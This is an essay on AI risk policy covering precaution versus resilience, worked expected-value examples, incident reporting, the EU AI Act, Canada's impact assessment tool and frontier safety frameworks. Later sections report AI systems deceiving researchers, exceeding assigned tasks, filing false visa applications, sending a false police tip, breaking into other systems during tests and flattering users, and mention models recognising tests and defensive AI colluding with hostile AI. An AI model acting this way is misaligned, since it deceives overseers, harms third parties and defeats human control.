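The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a hospital is considering AI that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients could die if the software misses cases that doctors would otherwise have looked for, or if the hospital goes without it and doctors miss cases it would have found. Nobody fully understands the dangers of either choice, so the principle rules out both.

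Sunstein thought that people find the strong version of the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some dangers. They notice vivid dangers and those that come from something new, while the familiar ways patients die seem natural. He still supported precaution in some cases. When a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its likelihood, he thought it could make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, as long as this does not mean giving up too much.

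Some opponents of precaution would shift the burden of proof to those who want restrictions. The philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle", which protects the freedom to innovate and under which anyone who proposes a restriction must account for the opportunities it would destroy. It is fair to consider those opportunities, but if a harm is irreversible, requiring proof of it first may delay a restriction until it is useless.

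In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel defends precaution and argues that a usable version of the principle must state how bad a harm has to be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what people should do in response. The response must also be proportionate, which Steel divides into consistency and efficiency. A measure is consistent if the rule that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent measures.

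Suppose a government adopts the rule that if an activity could plausibly cause a pandemic, people should take steps to prevent it. A company has built a model that may be able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Permanently banning AI from biology could also plausibly lead to a pandemic, by depriving the world of a vaccine that AI would have designed in time, so the rule counts against the ban as well as the model. A three-month delay while the company adds safeguards very probably passes the test of consistency, and so does requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to check what their customers order. If each would prevent the danger on its own, the government should choose the cheaper one.

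Steel's reply answers Sunstein as long as people apply the same standard of evidence to the danger and to the remedy. In many arguments about AI, people instead count any conceivable disaster on one side and only proven losses on the other. Even with a single standard, the government must decide how much evidence to require. If it acts on very slight evidence, almost every option will look dangerous and Sunstein's objection will apply again.

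### What a year's delay is worth

A calculation can show when it is better to wait. Suppose a city is considering using AI to manage its industrial wastewater. The system would save $10 million a year for ten years. There is a 10% chance that it has a fault that would permanently pollute the groundwater, causing a loss of $500 million. Nobody would notice the pollution until the ten years were over, so the city would collect its savings either way. The table gives the average result of each choice in millions of dollars.

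| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 50 |
| Wait a year for a test that settles whether there is a fault | 0.9 × 90 | 81 |
| Wait a year for a test that shows nothing | 90 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Start now, if engineers could stop the harm after a year | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 | 85 |

Waiting costs the city one year's savings, or $10 million. If the test is conclusive, the city will never start a faulty system, and it is $31 million better off on average than if it had started at once. If the test shows nothing, the city starts the system anyway with the same 10% chance of disaster, and has lost a year's savings. A pause is therefore valuable only if people use it to learn something.

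Real tests fall somewhere in between. Let *d* be the chance that the test finds the fault if there is one, and suppose that it never raises a false alarm. The value of waiting is then

40 + 41*d*,

which exceeds 50 once *d* is above about 24%. Even a test that misses three faults in four is worth slightly more than the year's savings that the city gives up to run it. This should reassure people who worry that testing AI is still unreliable, though only up to a point. If models learn to recognise tests, *d* could fall low enough that a delay achieves nothing.

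The last row changes only the discharge site, to a reservoir where engineers would discover any pollution within a year and could clean it up. A faulty system would then leave the city $50 million worse off, after counting that year's savings. Starting at once is now slightly better than waiting for a perfect test, because the city would learn whether the system is faulty by using it and could afford the loss if it is.

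Economists have studied this effect since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a piece of wilderness. A developer can put off building for a year but can't undo it afterwards. Arrow and Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more, an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage, because whoever makes it can no longer use what they learn.

The city can decide without knowing the exact chance of a fault. If the harm is irreversible and the test conclusive, waiting is better whenever that chance is above about 2.4%. If engineers can stop the harm after a year, the threshold rises to about 17%. Experts who disagree over whether the chance is 5% or 15% should therefore agree on testing first if the groundwater is at stake and on starting at once if the reservoir is. This partly answers the complaint that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to guide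 policy. It does not help when some experts think the chance is one in ten and others one in a million.

In the reservoir example, starting now is better than waiting only if the engineers are likely to discover the pollution early. If they discover it in the first year only half the time, and otherwise not until the end, starting now is worth $67.5 million, compared with $81 million for waiting. They would have to discover it in the first year about 89% of the time for starting now to be worth as much as waiting. Some harms from AI are also easy to stop but very hard to notice. The American health-care algorithm that predicted cost disadvantaged Black patients for years, although its makers could have changed what it predicted at almost any time.

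Whether to wait also depends on who bears the loss. If a company kept all the savings and its neighbours bore the loss, starting now would be worth $100 million to the company and waiting only $81 million. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies are in this position with diffuse harms to society, such as the destabilising of political institutions. They have little reason to prepare for rare disasters that would harm others, and he thinks regulators should require them to prepare. The example supports him on this point, since the company and the public would disagree about waiting even if they agreed about every probability.

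The calculation also ignores how gains and losses are distributed, so it treats a large loss to a few people as equal to small gains for many. It assumes that a year's delay loses exactly a year's benefit, but a company racing its competitors might lose its whole market in that time. A restriction can also cause permanent losses, as when patients die before a useful drug arrives.

### Resilience as the rival strategy

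The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies relied too heavily on preventing predicted dangers. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he recommended more resilience, meaning the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and to learn from them. Money that a society spends on preventing a danger that never comes cannot be spent on one that nobody predicted. Wealth, knowledge and good communications help with almost any emergency.

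Wildavsky also argued that safety and danger often come from the same activity. People are more likely to have a heart attack while jogging than while sitting down, but those who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks overall. A rule that allowed only activities without foreseeable dangers would forbid jogging and make people less healthy. He therefore favoured trial and error, though he accepted prevention where people can predict a danger well and know how to avert it.

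Trial and error works when people survive the error and find out about it. If a city permanently pollutes its groundwater, other cities can learn from the mistake, but it is too late for that city to protect its own water.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what resilience to AI could involve in practice. They distinguish controls on which AI systems exist and who can use them from measures that reduce the damage those systems cause. They expect the controls to become less effective as training AI gets cheaper. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The table uses their examples of adaptation.

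| Kind of measure | What it reduces | AI-written emails that trick staff into revealing secrets | AI fakes that mislead voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The harmful use | Make staff's contact details harder to find | Make interference in elections a crime |
| Defence | The initial harm | Train staff and warn them of suspicious emails | Run public awareness campaigns and use tools that detect AI content |
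| Remedy | The damage that follows | Plant false documents that mislead whoever steals them | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, hold the election again |

Most of these measures need anticipation. An organization has to think about fraudulent emails before it can train staff to spot them, and an election commission will find it hard to look impartial if it starts discussing a rerun only after a scandal. Bernardi and colleagues point out that adaptation can respond to harm or prepare for it. Resilience is therefore an alternative mainly to early restrictions on AI, and it does not weaken the case for anticipation.

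### The case against extraordinary measures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made resilience central to their proposals in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They asked policymakers to reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. In May 2026 they developed the argument in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson's view that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation.

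Three marks, they argue, make a government's intervention extraordinary:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harms that people expect but have not demonstrated.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

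These marks do not make a measure wrong, but the more of them it has, the stronger its justification must be, especially if a less restrictive measure would also work. Kapoor and Narayanan regard American export controls on AI chips as modest, and think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time to prepare. They object to going much further. Limiting nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes force, and was feasible only because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a government determined to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to license more and more research and publishing.

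They point to earlier attempts of this kind. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions on encryption, which now protects online banking and shopping.

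Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence for resilience also comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find flaws in software far faster than people can. These programs help attackers, but defenders use them too and know their own systems better, so software has become safer without governments having to restrict the programs. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years were still painful, with teenagers able to knock major shopping sites offline.

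Software is an unusually favourable example, because its makers can send a repair to millions of computers in a day. Nobody can protect people that quickly after a new virus is released. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Both would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. These measures are sensible, but they are precautionary and restrict laboratories and suppliers that have done nothing wrong. By the essay's own criteria, then, the line between resilience and extraordinary intervention is less sharp than it first seems.

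A more serious difficulty is that governments may not build the resilience, which would take new laws, money, and cooperation between many agencies, schools, hospitals and power companies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is poor at this and that its record is underwhelming. If governments don't build it, the alternative to restricting a model may be doing very little. They answer that a restriction without resilience is fragile, since one discovery that makes training cheaper could defeat it and leave everyone unprepared. That risk is a good reason to strengthen hospitals and power grids during any delay a restriction provides, though it does little to justify refusing the delay.

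### Replies from people who expect faster change

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, expects AI to start improving itself within a few years and to become far more capable than people. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay mainly about how fast and how far AI will advance, but it also rejects the essay's treatment of "speculative" risks. Narayanan and Kapoor define these as risks that might turn out to be zero once people learn more. They include the danger that AI will catastrophically pursue the wrong goals, but not nuclear war, because they think further observation is unlikely to settle how probable it is.

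The forecasters reply that the distinction fails. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war also rest on judgement, and two teams of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed by a factor of ten. There is also no precise model of whether AI will erode social trust, yet Narayanan and Kapoor take that danger seriously. The reply is persuasive on this point, because certainty about a risk varies by degree and there is no clear level of uncertainty at which people may ignore it.

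The AI Futures Project also uses the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. Some people saw how fast cases were growing and expected a global disaster. Others noted that very bad outcomes are rare and that the alarming forecasts depended on unproven assumptions. Waiting for proof of those assumptions would have meant waiting until the virus was everywhere.

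One case proves little, and the forecasters acknowledge this by mentioning the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, when nothing happened. But it is harder to reject their more modest conclusion that people who are very unsure whether something is dangerous should not act as though they were certain it is safe. That is a reason for a government to take the danger seriously, though it is not enough to decide whether to restrict AI, fund defences or do more research.

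The forecasters' objection to resilience itself concerns AI that pursues its own goals. People may be able to defend against criminals who use AI if they have AI too. But if the defenders' AI also has the wrong goals, it might cooperate with the AI it is meant to defend against, and adding more defensive AI would not make anyone safer. The objection depends on AI becoming much more capable and on people failing to give it the right goals, both of which Narayanan and Kapoor think less likely than the forecasters do. If the forecasters are right, the case for early action is strongest here, because the harm would be irreversible and no one could learn from it.

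Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the forecasters less in practice than the titles of their papers suggest. The forecasters call themselves perhaps 75% allies of the pair. Both sides want companies to disclose more, governments to protect whistleblowers, and developers to report incidents.

*A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* (2026), written by three researchers with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila, shows how the strategies can be combined. According to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, the guide recommends that governments stop relying only on predicted probabilities. They could also make society less vulnerable, keep harm from spreading, and preserve their ability to adapt. Suppose all the hospitals in a region want to use the same AI to decide which patients to see first. The health authority might make each hospital practise working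 without it, have some hospitals use a different system so that one fault cannot affect them all, and insist on contracts it can end quickly.

The health authority would take all of these steps before anything had gone wrong, without having to predict what the fault will be. The guide's supporters do not treat resilience as a reason to wait. Régis and colleagues stress the need to decide despite uncertainty, since people are already building AI into public services and workplaces.

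### Learning from incidents

A strategy that relies on correction needs a way to discover what has gone wrong. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months, killing 56 people. British investigators put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the metal cracked. Makers of later aircraft used the findings, but the findings came too late for the passengers of the second plane, which had taken off before anyone knew what caused the first crash.

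Incident reporting is meant to shorten that delay and spread the lesson. Bengio and colleagues define it as systematically documenting and sharing cases in which AI has directly or indirectly caused harm. Many schemes also collect near misses, so that people can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted false visa applications, the American government began to build a system for reporting AI incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes the first steps. A White House task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for training and testing advanced AI agents.

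The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition doesn't require anyone outside the company to be affected, and it is broader than the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires harm. The visa applications seem to fit the agencies' definition. It excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, because those call for a different remedy. The agencies separately define near misses as events that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

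Companies that follow the guidance would keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did, look for the underlying cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Hoefer argues that, over time, many reports of these investigations could show which controls keep failing and which alarming behaviour rarely leads to harm. Courts could also use the reports to tell foreseeable failures from new ones. The reports would also help testers anticipate harms by giving them real behaviour to look for.

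A company can report a problem only after noticing it. Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay. A rule that required a report within a day of discovery would have shortened the delay by some days, but it would not have affected the two months before discovery. Companies would also need a duty to review what their agents have done.

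An honest report can give people who sue the company evidence of what its engineers knew and when, as can a record of a foreseen harm. Protection like that given to pilots who report their own mistakes would help here too.

Even a complete record of incidents would not show which responses work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied 9,705 entries from three incident databases, using one news article for each entry. They had a language model classify the responses reported in 6,893 of the entries. They had to add four categories to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk: restricting or correcting a system, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. These four categories accounted for 37% to 42% of the labels in each database.

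The researchers did not check whether companies carried out the responses they announced, or whether the harm stopped. A company's announcement that it has fixed its chatbot counts as a response even if the chatbot fails again the next day. They also argue that denial delays the feedback that regulators and victims need. Learning from an incident requires someone to check later whether the remedy worked.

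### When each strategy works best

The fourth premise is true of only some harms. Whether to act before a harm has been shown depends on how bad and how permanent the harm would be, how much people could learn by waiting, and how quickly they would notice a mistake.

| Strategy | Conditions that favour it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the system until tests are complete | The harm would be severe and permanent, a test has a fair chance of finding the fault, and delay costs little | AI that could permanently pollute a city's groundwater |
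| Release it, watch closely and be ready to withdraw it | People would notice the harm soon and could undo most of it | A chatbot that may flatter its users |
| Build resilience | Many people could cause the harm, or nobody knows what form it will take | Fraudulent emails written with AI |
| Wait, and compensate anyone harmed | Possible losses are small, money can make them good, and victims can easily show what happened | A travel assistant that sometimes books the wrong hotel |

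The hardest cases combine a severe and permanent harm with tests that reveal little. If the wastewater system had a 25% chance of a fault that no test could detect, starting it would lose $25 million on average, and the city should not use it. If the chance were 10%, a city that cares only about averages should go ahead. If nobody knows which figure is closer, the decision depends on how much the community is willing to risk on a guess, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

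The best strategy may also depend on how a model is released. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on computers the company controlled. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot take them back, so it has reason to test the model far more thoroughly beforehand than if it were offering it as an online service.

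## Rules that apply before harm occurs

Rules that apply before harm occurs can take several forms. Suppose a government accepts the principle that AI should not help people deceive others, and a company plans to sell software that clones voices. The government could forbid any service that copies a voice without the speaker's consent. It could require the company to identify before launch who might be harmed and what to do about it. It could set a threshold, so that if more than a third of listeners in a test mistake the clone for the real person, the company must add safeguards or stop. Or it could let the company sell to fifty known customers first and see how they use the software.

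Some of these rules require more foresight than others. To write a good prohibition, lawmakers must know which use is harmful and be confident that almost no instance of it is worth allowing. They can require a staged release if they only suspect that something may go wrong and that the first users will reveal it.

| Form | What people must foresee | What triggers it | Who usually checks | How it tends to fail |
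|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | A particular harmful use | Selling or using the system | A regulator, often after a complaint | The wording misses the next variant, or catches harmless uses |
| Prior assessment | That a type of system could do serious harm | A plan to build or use such a system | Often the organisation that wants to use it | Staff fill in the form and build what they had planned anyway |
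| Threshold | Which measurement will give warning, and how early | A test result, or the computing power used in training | Often the developer, sometimes outside testers | The test misses the danger, or the developer moves the threshold |
| Staged release | That early use will reveal problems | Each decision to widen access | The developer and the first users | The harm appears slowly, or a rival releases an equivalent |

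### What the EU forbids

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some uses of AI since February 2025. The banned uses include social scoring, predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on social scoring is probably the clearest case of foresight, since lawmakers adopted it before any EU country had built a general scheme for rating its citizens.

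In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

The law prohibits selling a system in only two cases, because banning every system that could produce such pictures would have removed many ordinary image generators from the market. In the first, the system's purpose is to produce the material, as with apps that "undress" people in photographs. In the second, the system's design makes such output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company with a general image generator can therefore stay within the law by, for example, cleaning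 its training data, filtering requests and correcting misuse that people report. The safeguards must match the state of the art, so a filter that is adequate in 2026 may be inadequate by 2028.

Users break the new rules only if they set out to make abuse material. The law also lets testers try to get a system to produce such material, where national law allows it. Without that exception, a company could not easily check whether its safeguards work.

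Lawmakers could have written these bans much earlier, because the harm was obvious to researchers by 2019. That year the Dutch company Deeptrace counted the deepfake videos it could find online and reported that 96% were pornography made without consent. EU lawmakers agreed on a ban seven years later, after people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of others. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) describes the ban as "direct fallout from the Grok scandal".

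### What applies in December 2026

The regulation that added the bans also postponed much of the rest of the Act. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Applies now? |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
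| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Risk management and rights assessments for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Risk management for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No |

The duties for listed uses were originally due in August 2026. The EU delayed them mainly because the technical standards for compliance and the national authorities that will supervise companies were not ready in time. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that the full list of standards was still unpublished after its deadline.

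Older systems get more time, and some may never have to comply. If a company sells one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the tool afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Companies that sell to private customers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, including ones that might fix faults.

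### Foreseeable misuse

When the duty to manage risk applies, it will fall on providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. The provider must then estimate the risks under both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", add what it learns from data collected after release, and adopt measures to reduce the risks. Before release, it must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it chose beforehand.

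In the Act, misuse covers any use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, whether or not it is criminal. Suppose a provider sells a tool that ranks job applicants to help recruiters decide whose application to read first. A recruiter with 900 applications will predictably read the top 50 and reject the rest. The provider has to consider what happens to a good applicant in 51st place, and might decide to place some lower-ranked applicants near the top of every list.

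The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the information it gives customers. It probably does not cover the harm that results when ten employers buy the same tool and all reject the same person, because that harm comes from how many employers chose the tool. The Act also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but does not define how much risk is acceptable. In hiring and most other listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance before the sale, and a public authority may examine it later.

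### Assessing the effect on rights

A provider cannot know everywhere its customers will use its system, so the Act also requires some deployers, the organisations that use AI, to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, these deployers must describe how, how often and for how long they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harms those groups could suffer. They must also describe how people will oversee the system and how the deployer will respond if those harms occur, including how people can complain.

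The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A town council that buys a hiring tool will have to assess its effect on applicants, but a supermarket chain that buys the same tool generally will not, even if it rejects far more people.

The deployer must complete this assessment before first using the system and send the results to a supervising authority, but it does not need the authority's permission to go ahead. The July 2026 amendments let deployers reuse relevant parts of the assessments they already carry out under data protection law. This saves work, but it could lead staff to paste an answer about privacy into a question about discrimination.

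### How Canada turns answers into duties

Canada's federal government has used a more mechanical method since 2019. A department that wants software to make or support decisions about people must fill in a questionnaire, and the score determines what else it has to do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, scored up to 169 points in total, and 41 about safeguards, scored up to 77. The risk questions cover the data, the people affected, and whether anyone can reverse the decision, among other subjects.

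Suppose a department wants software to recommend which disability claims to refuse, and the department's answers about risk add up to 90 points, or 53% of the maximum. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%, so the system is at Level III.

A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards deducts 15% from its risk score. A score of 90 then becomes 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. The deduction is all or nothing and starts at 62 points for safeguards, so a department with 61 gets no deduction.

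The table shows some of the duties at each level, according to the April 2023 text of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who must review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| A person must make the final decision | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Special approval | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

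In the example, one more point for safeguards could therefore determine whether a person has to make the final decision on each disability claim. Any scoring system with levels has this kind of problem at its boundaries, but the sudden discount makes it worse because a small change in one answer can move the score by 15%.

A more serious flaw is that the instructions require staff who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. If the department in the example could not answer questions that would have added six points, its score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the system would be at Level II even without the discount. A team can therefore get a lower risk level by knowing less about its system. A cautious rule would give unknown answers the highest score, which would also give staff a reason to find out.

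The process includes some protection against mistakes in the assessment. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase, repeat it before the system goes into use, and publish the final version. They must also review it regularly, because the Secretariat accepts that people cannot fully anticipate the risks during development. Systems at Level II and above need a reviewer, whose first task is to check the answers and the level, according to the *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025). But Level I systems need no reviewer, so an expert is least likely to see the mistakes that lower a score the most.

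The department also chooses its own reviewers. The guide recommends people from outside the department and treats payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest. Departments may publish a summary instead of the full review, and they can reject the reviewers' recommendations. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system that helps staff manage benefit files show a risk score of only 30. The system was at Level I, so it needed no peer review and no notice telling people about it.

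The Secretariat has changed the questions and the scoring several times, as the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes. It could fix the rule about unknown answers in the same way.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Other assessment methods are not legally required. HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024 to accompany its treaty on AI, focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A team first examines the setting to decide how much assessment the system needs. It then consults the people affected, judges how serious, widespread, reversible and likely each harm would be, and plans how to reduce it.

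The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, covers all of an organisation's work on AI risk. It groups this work under four verbs: govern, map, measure and manage. It advises developers to stop safely when a system presents an unacceptable risk, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept. ISO/IEC 42005, a narrower international standard from 2025, gives guidance on when to carry out an impact assessment for a particular system, what to document, and how to connect the results with the rest of the organisation's risk management.

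California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding, but it covers only developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

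| | Binding? | What it produces | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | No | An assessment of effects on rights and a plan to reduce them | Whoever adopts the method |
| NIST framework | No | A company-wide process for handling risk | The company |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | No, unless a contract or law refers to it | A documented assessment of one system | The company or its customers |
| SB 53 | Yes, for the largest developers | A public safety framework and reports | California's attorney general can seek penalties |

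SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework says, then makes it unlawful for the company to violate that framework. This is sensible because developers understand the subject better than legislators do. It also rewards vague promises, because a company that commits to little is less likely to violate its framework.

### Thresholds for the most capable models

A threshold suits harms that depend on what a model can do. The EU AI Act uses one to decide which models present "systemic risk", which it defines partly by "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety or society that can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer to evaluate a qualifying model, including by red teaming, reduce its systemic risks, protect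 it from theft and report serious incidents.

The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed computing threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover. Companies' own rules therefore use tests of what a model can do.

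These rules are called frontier safety frameworks. In each, a company describes an ability that would make severe harm much more likely, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and says what safeguards it will have before releasing a model with that ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level could open entirely new routes and needs safeguards even during development.

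The company has to set off the alarm before the model becomes dangerous, because safeguards take time to build and tests can understate what a model can do. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it scored *D* on a test of laboratory skills, that scores rise by *g* points a month, that *t* months pass between one test and the moment when new safeguards could be ready, and that the test may understate the model's ability by *e* points. The company should act when the score reaches

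*D* − *g* × *t* − *e*.

If a score of 80 is dangerous, scores rise by 3 points a month, the delay is 4 months and the test may be 8 points too low, the company should act at 80 − 12 − 8, or 60. If progress doubles in speed, it should act at 48. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) uses the same idea, with alerts designed to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. A lower trigger gives more warning but places costly safeguards on more models that would have been harmless without them.

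In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards, before anyone was known to have misused it. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them, but it could no longer rule this out. It added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons and strengthened its defences against theft of the model.

Companies can also change their thresholds. In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped that commitment, partly on the ground that stopping alone would achieve little while rivals continued, and instead committed the company to publishing regular risk reports. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable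 safeguards. Both companies have a point about competition, but relaxing safeguards because a rival behaves badly reduces protection when the public most needs it.

A threshold can also fail because people disagree about what it means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model "High" for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Outsiders can hardly check whether a company complied with a rule when the company both wrote the rule and explains afterwards what it meant.

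*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that leading AI companies' safety practices often depart from established risk management, or may even undermine it. Normally, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable. An aircraft designer, for example, might require that no single failure can kill anyone. A capability threshold specifies that a model could help someone make a weapon, but not how likely anyone is to try or how many deaths would be too many to accept. This omission is understandable where nobody can estimate the likelihood, but it leaves out the most important judgement, which is how much risk to accept.

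### The model that OpenAI did not release

Frontier safety frameworks mostly concern what a model can do, but developers can also hold a model back because of how it behaves. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier in September.

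*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI cancelled the model because in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive the company's researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend.

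OpenAI applied a pre-emptive rule when it blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour problems found in testing, before any customer had the model. In April 2025, by contrast, it had launched a flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts, and afterwards it promised to let behaviour problems block a launch.

The decision is weaker evidence of what would happen under more pressure. OpenAI already had a new model on the market, so it gave up an improvement but kept its competitive position. It also wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. A company could reach the opposite decision by the same process, and outsiders might never learn that a model had come close to the limit. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

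A rule about release also does not cover a model's use inside the company. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 did so during tests. A model that might deceive its developers or exceed its instructions can be dangerous as soon as someone gives it a task.

### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation for the companies that build the most advanced AI. They would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

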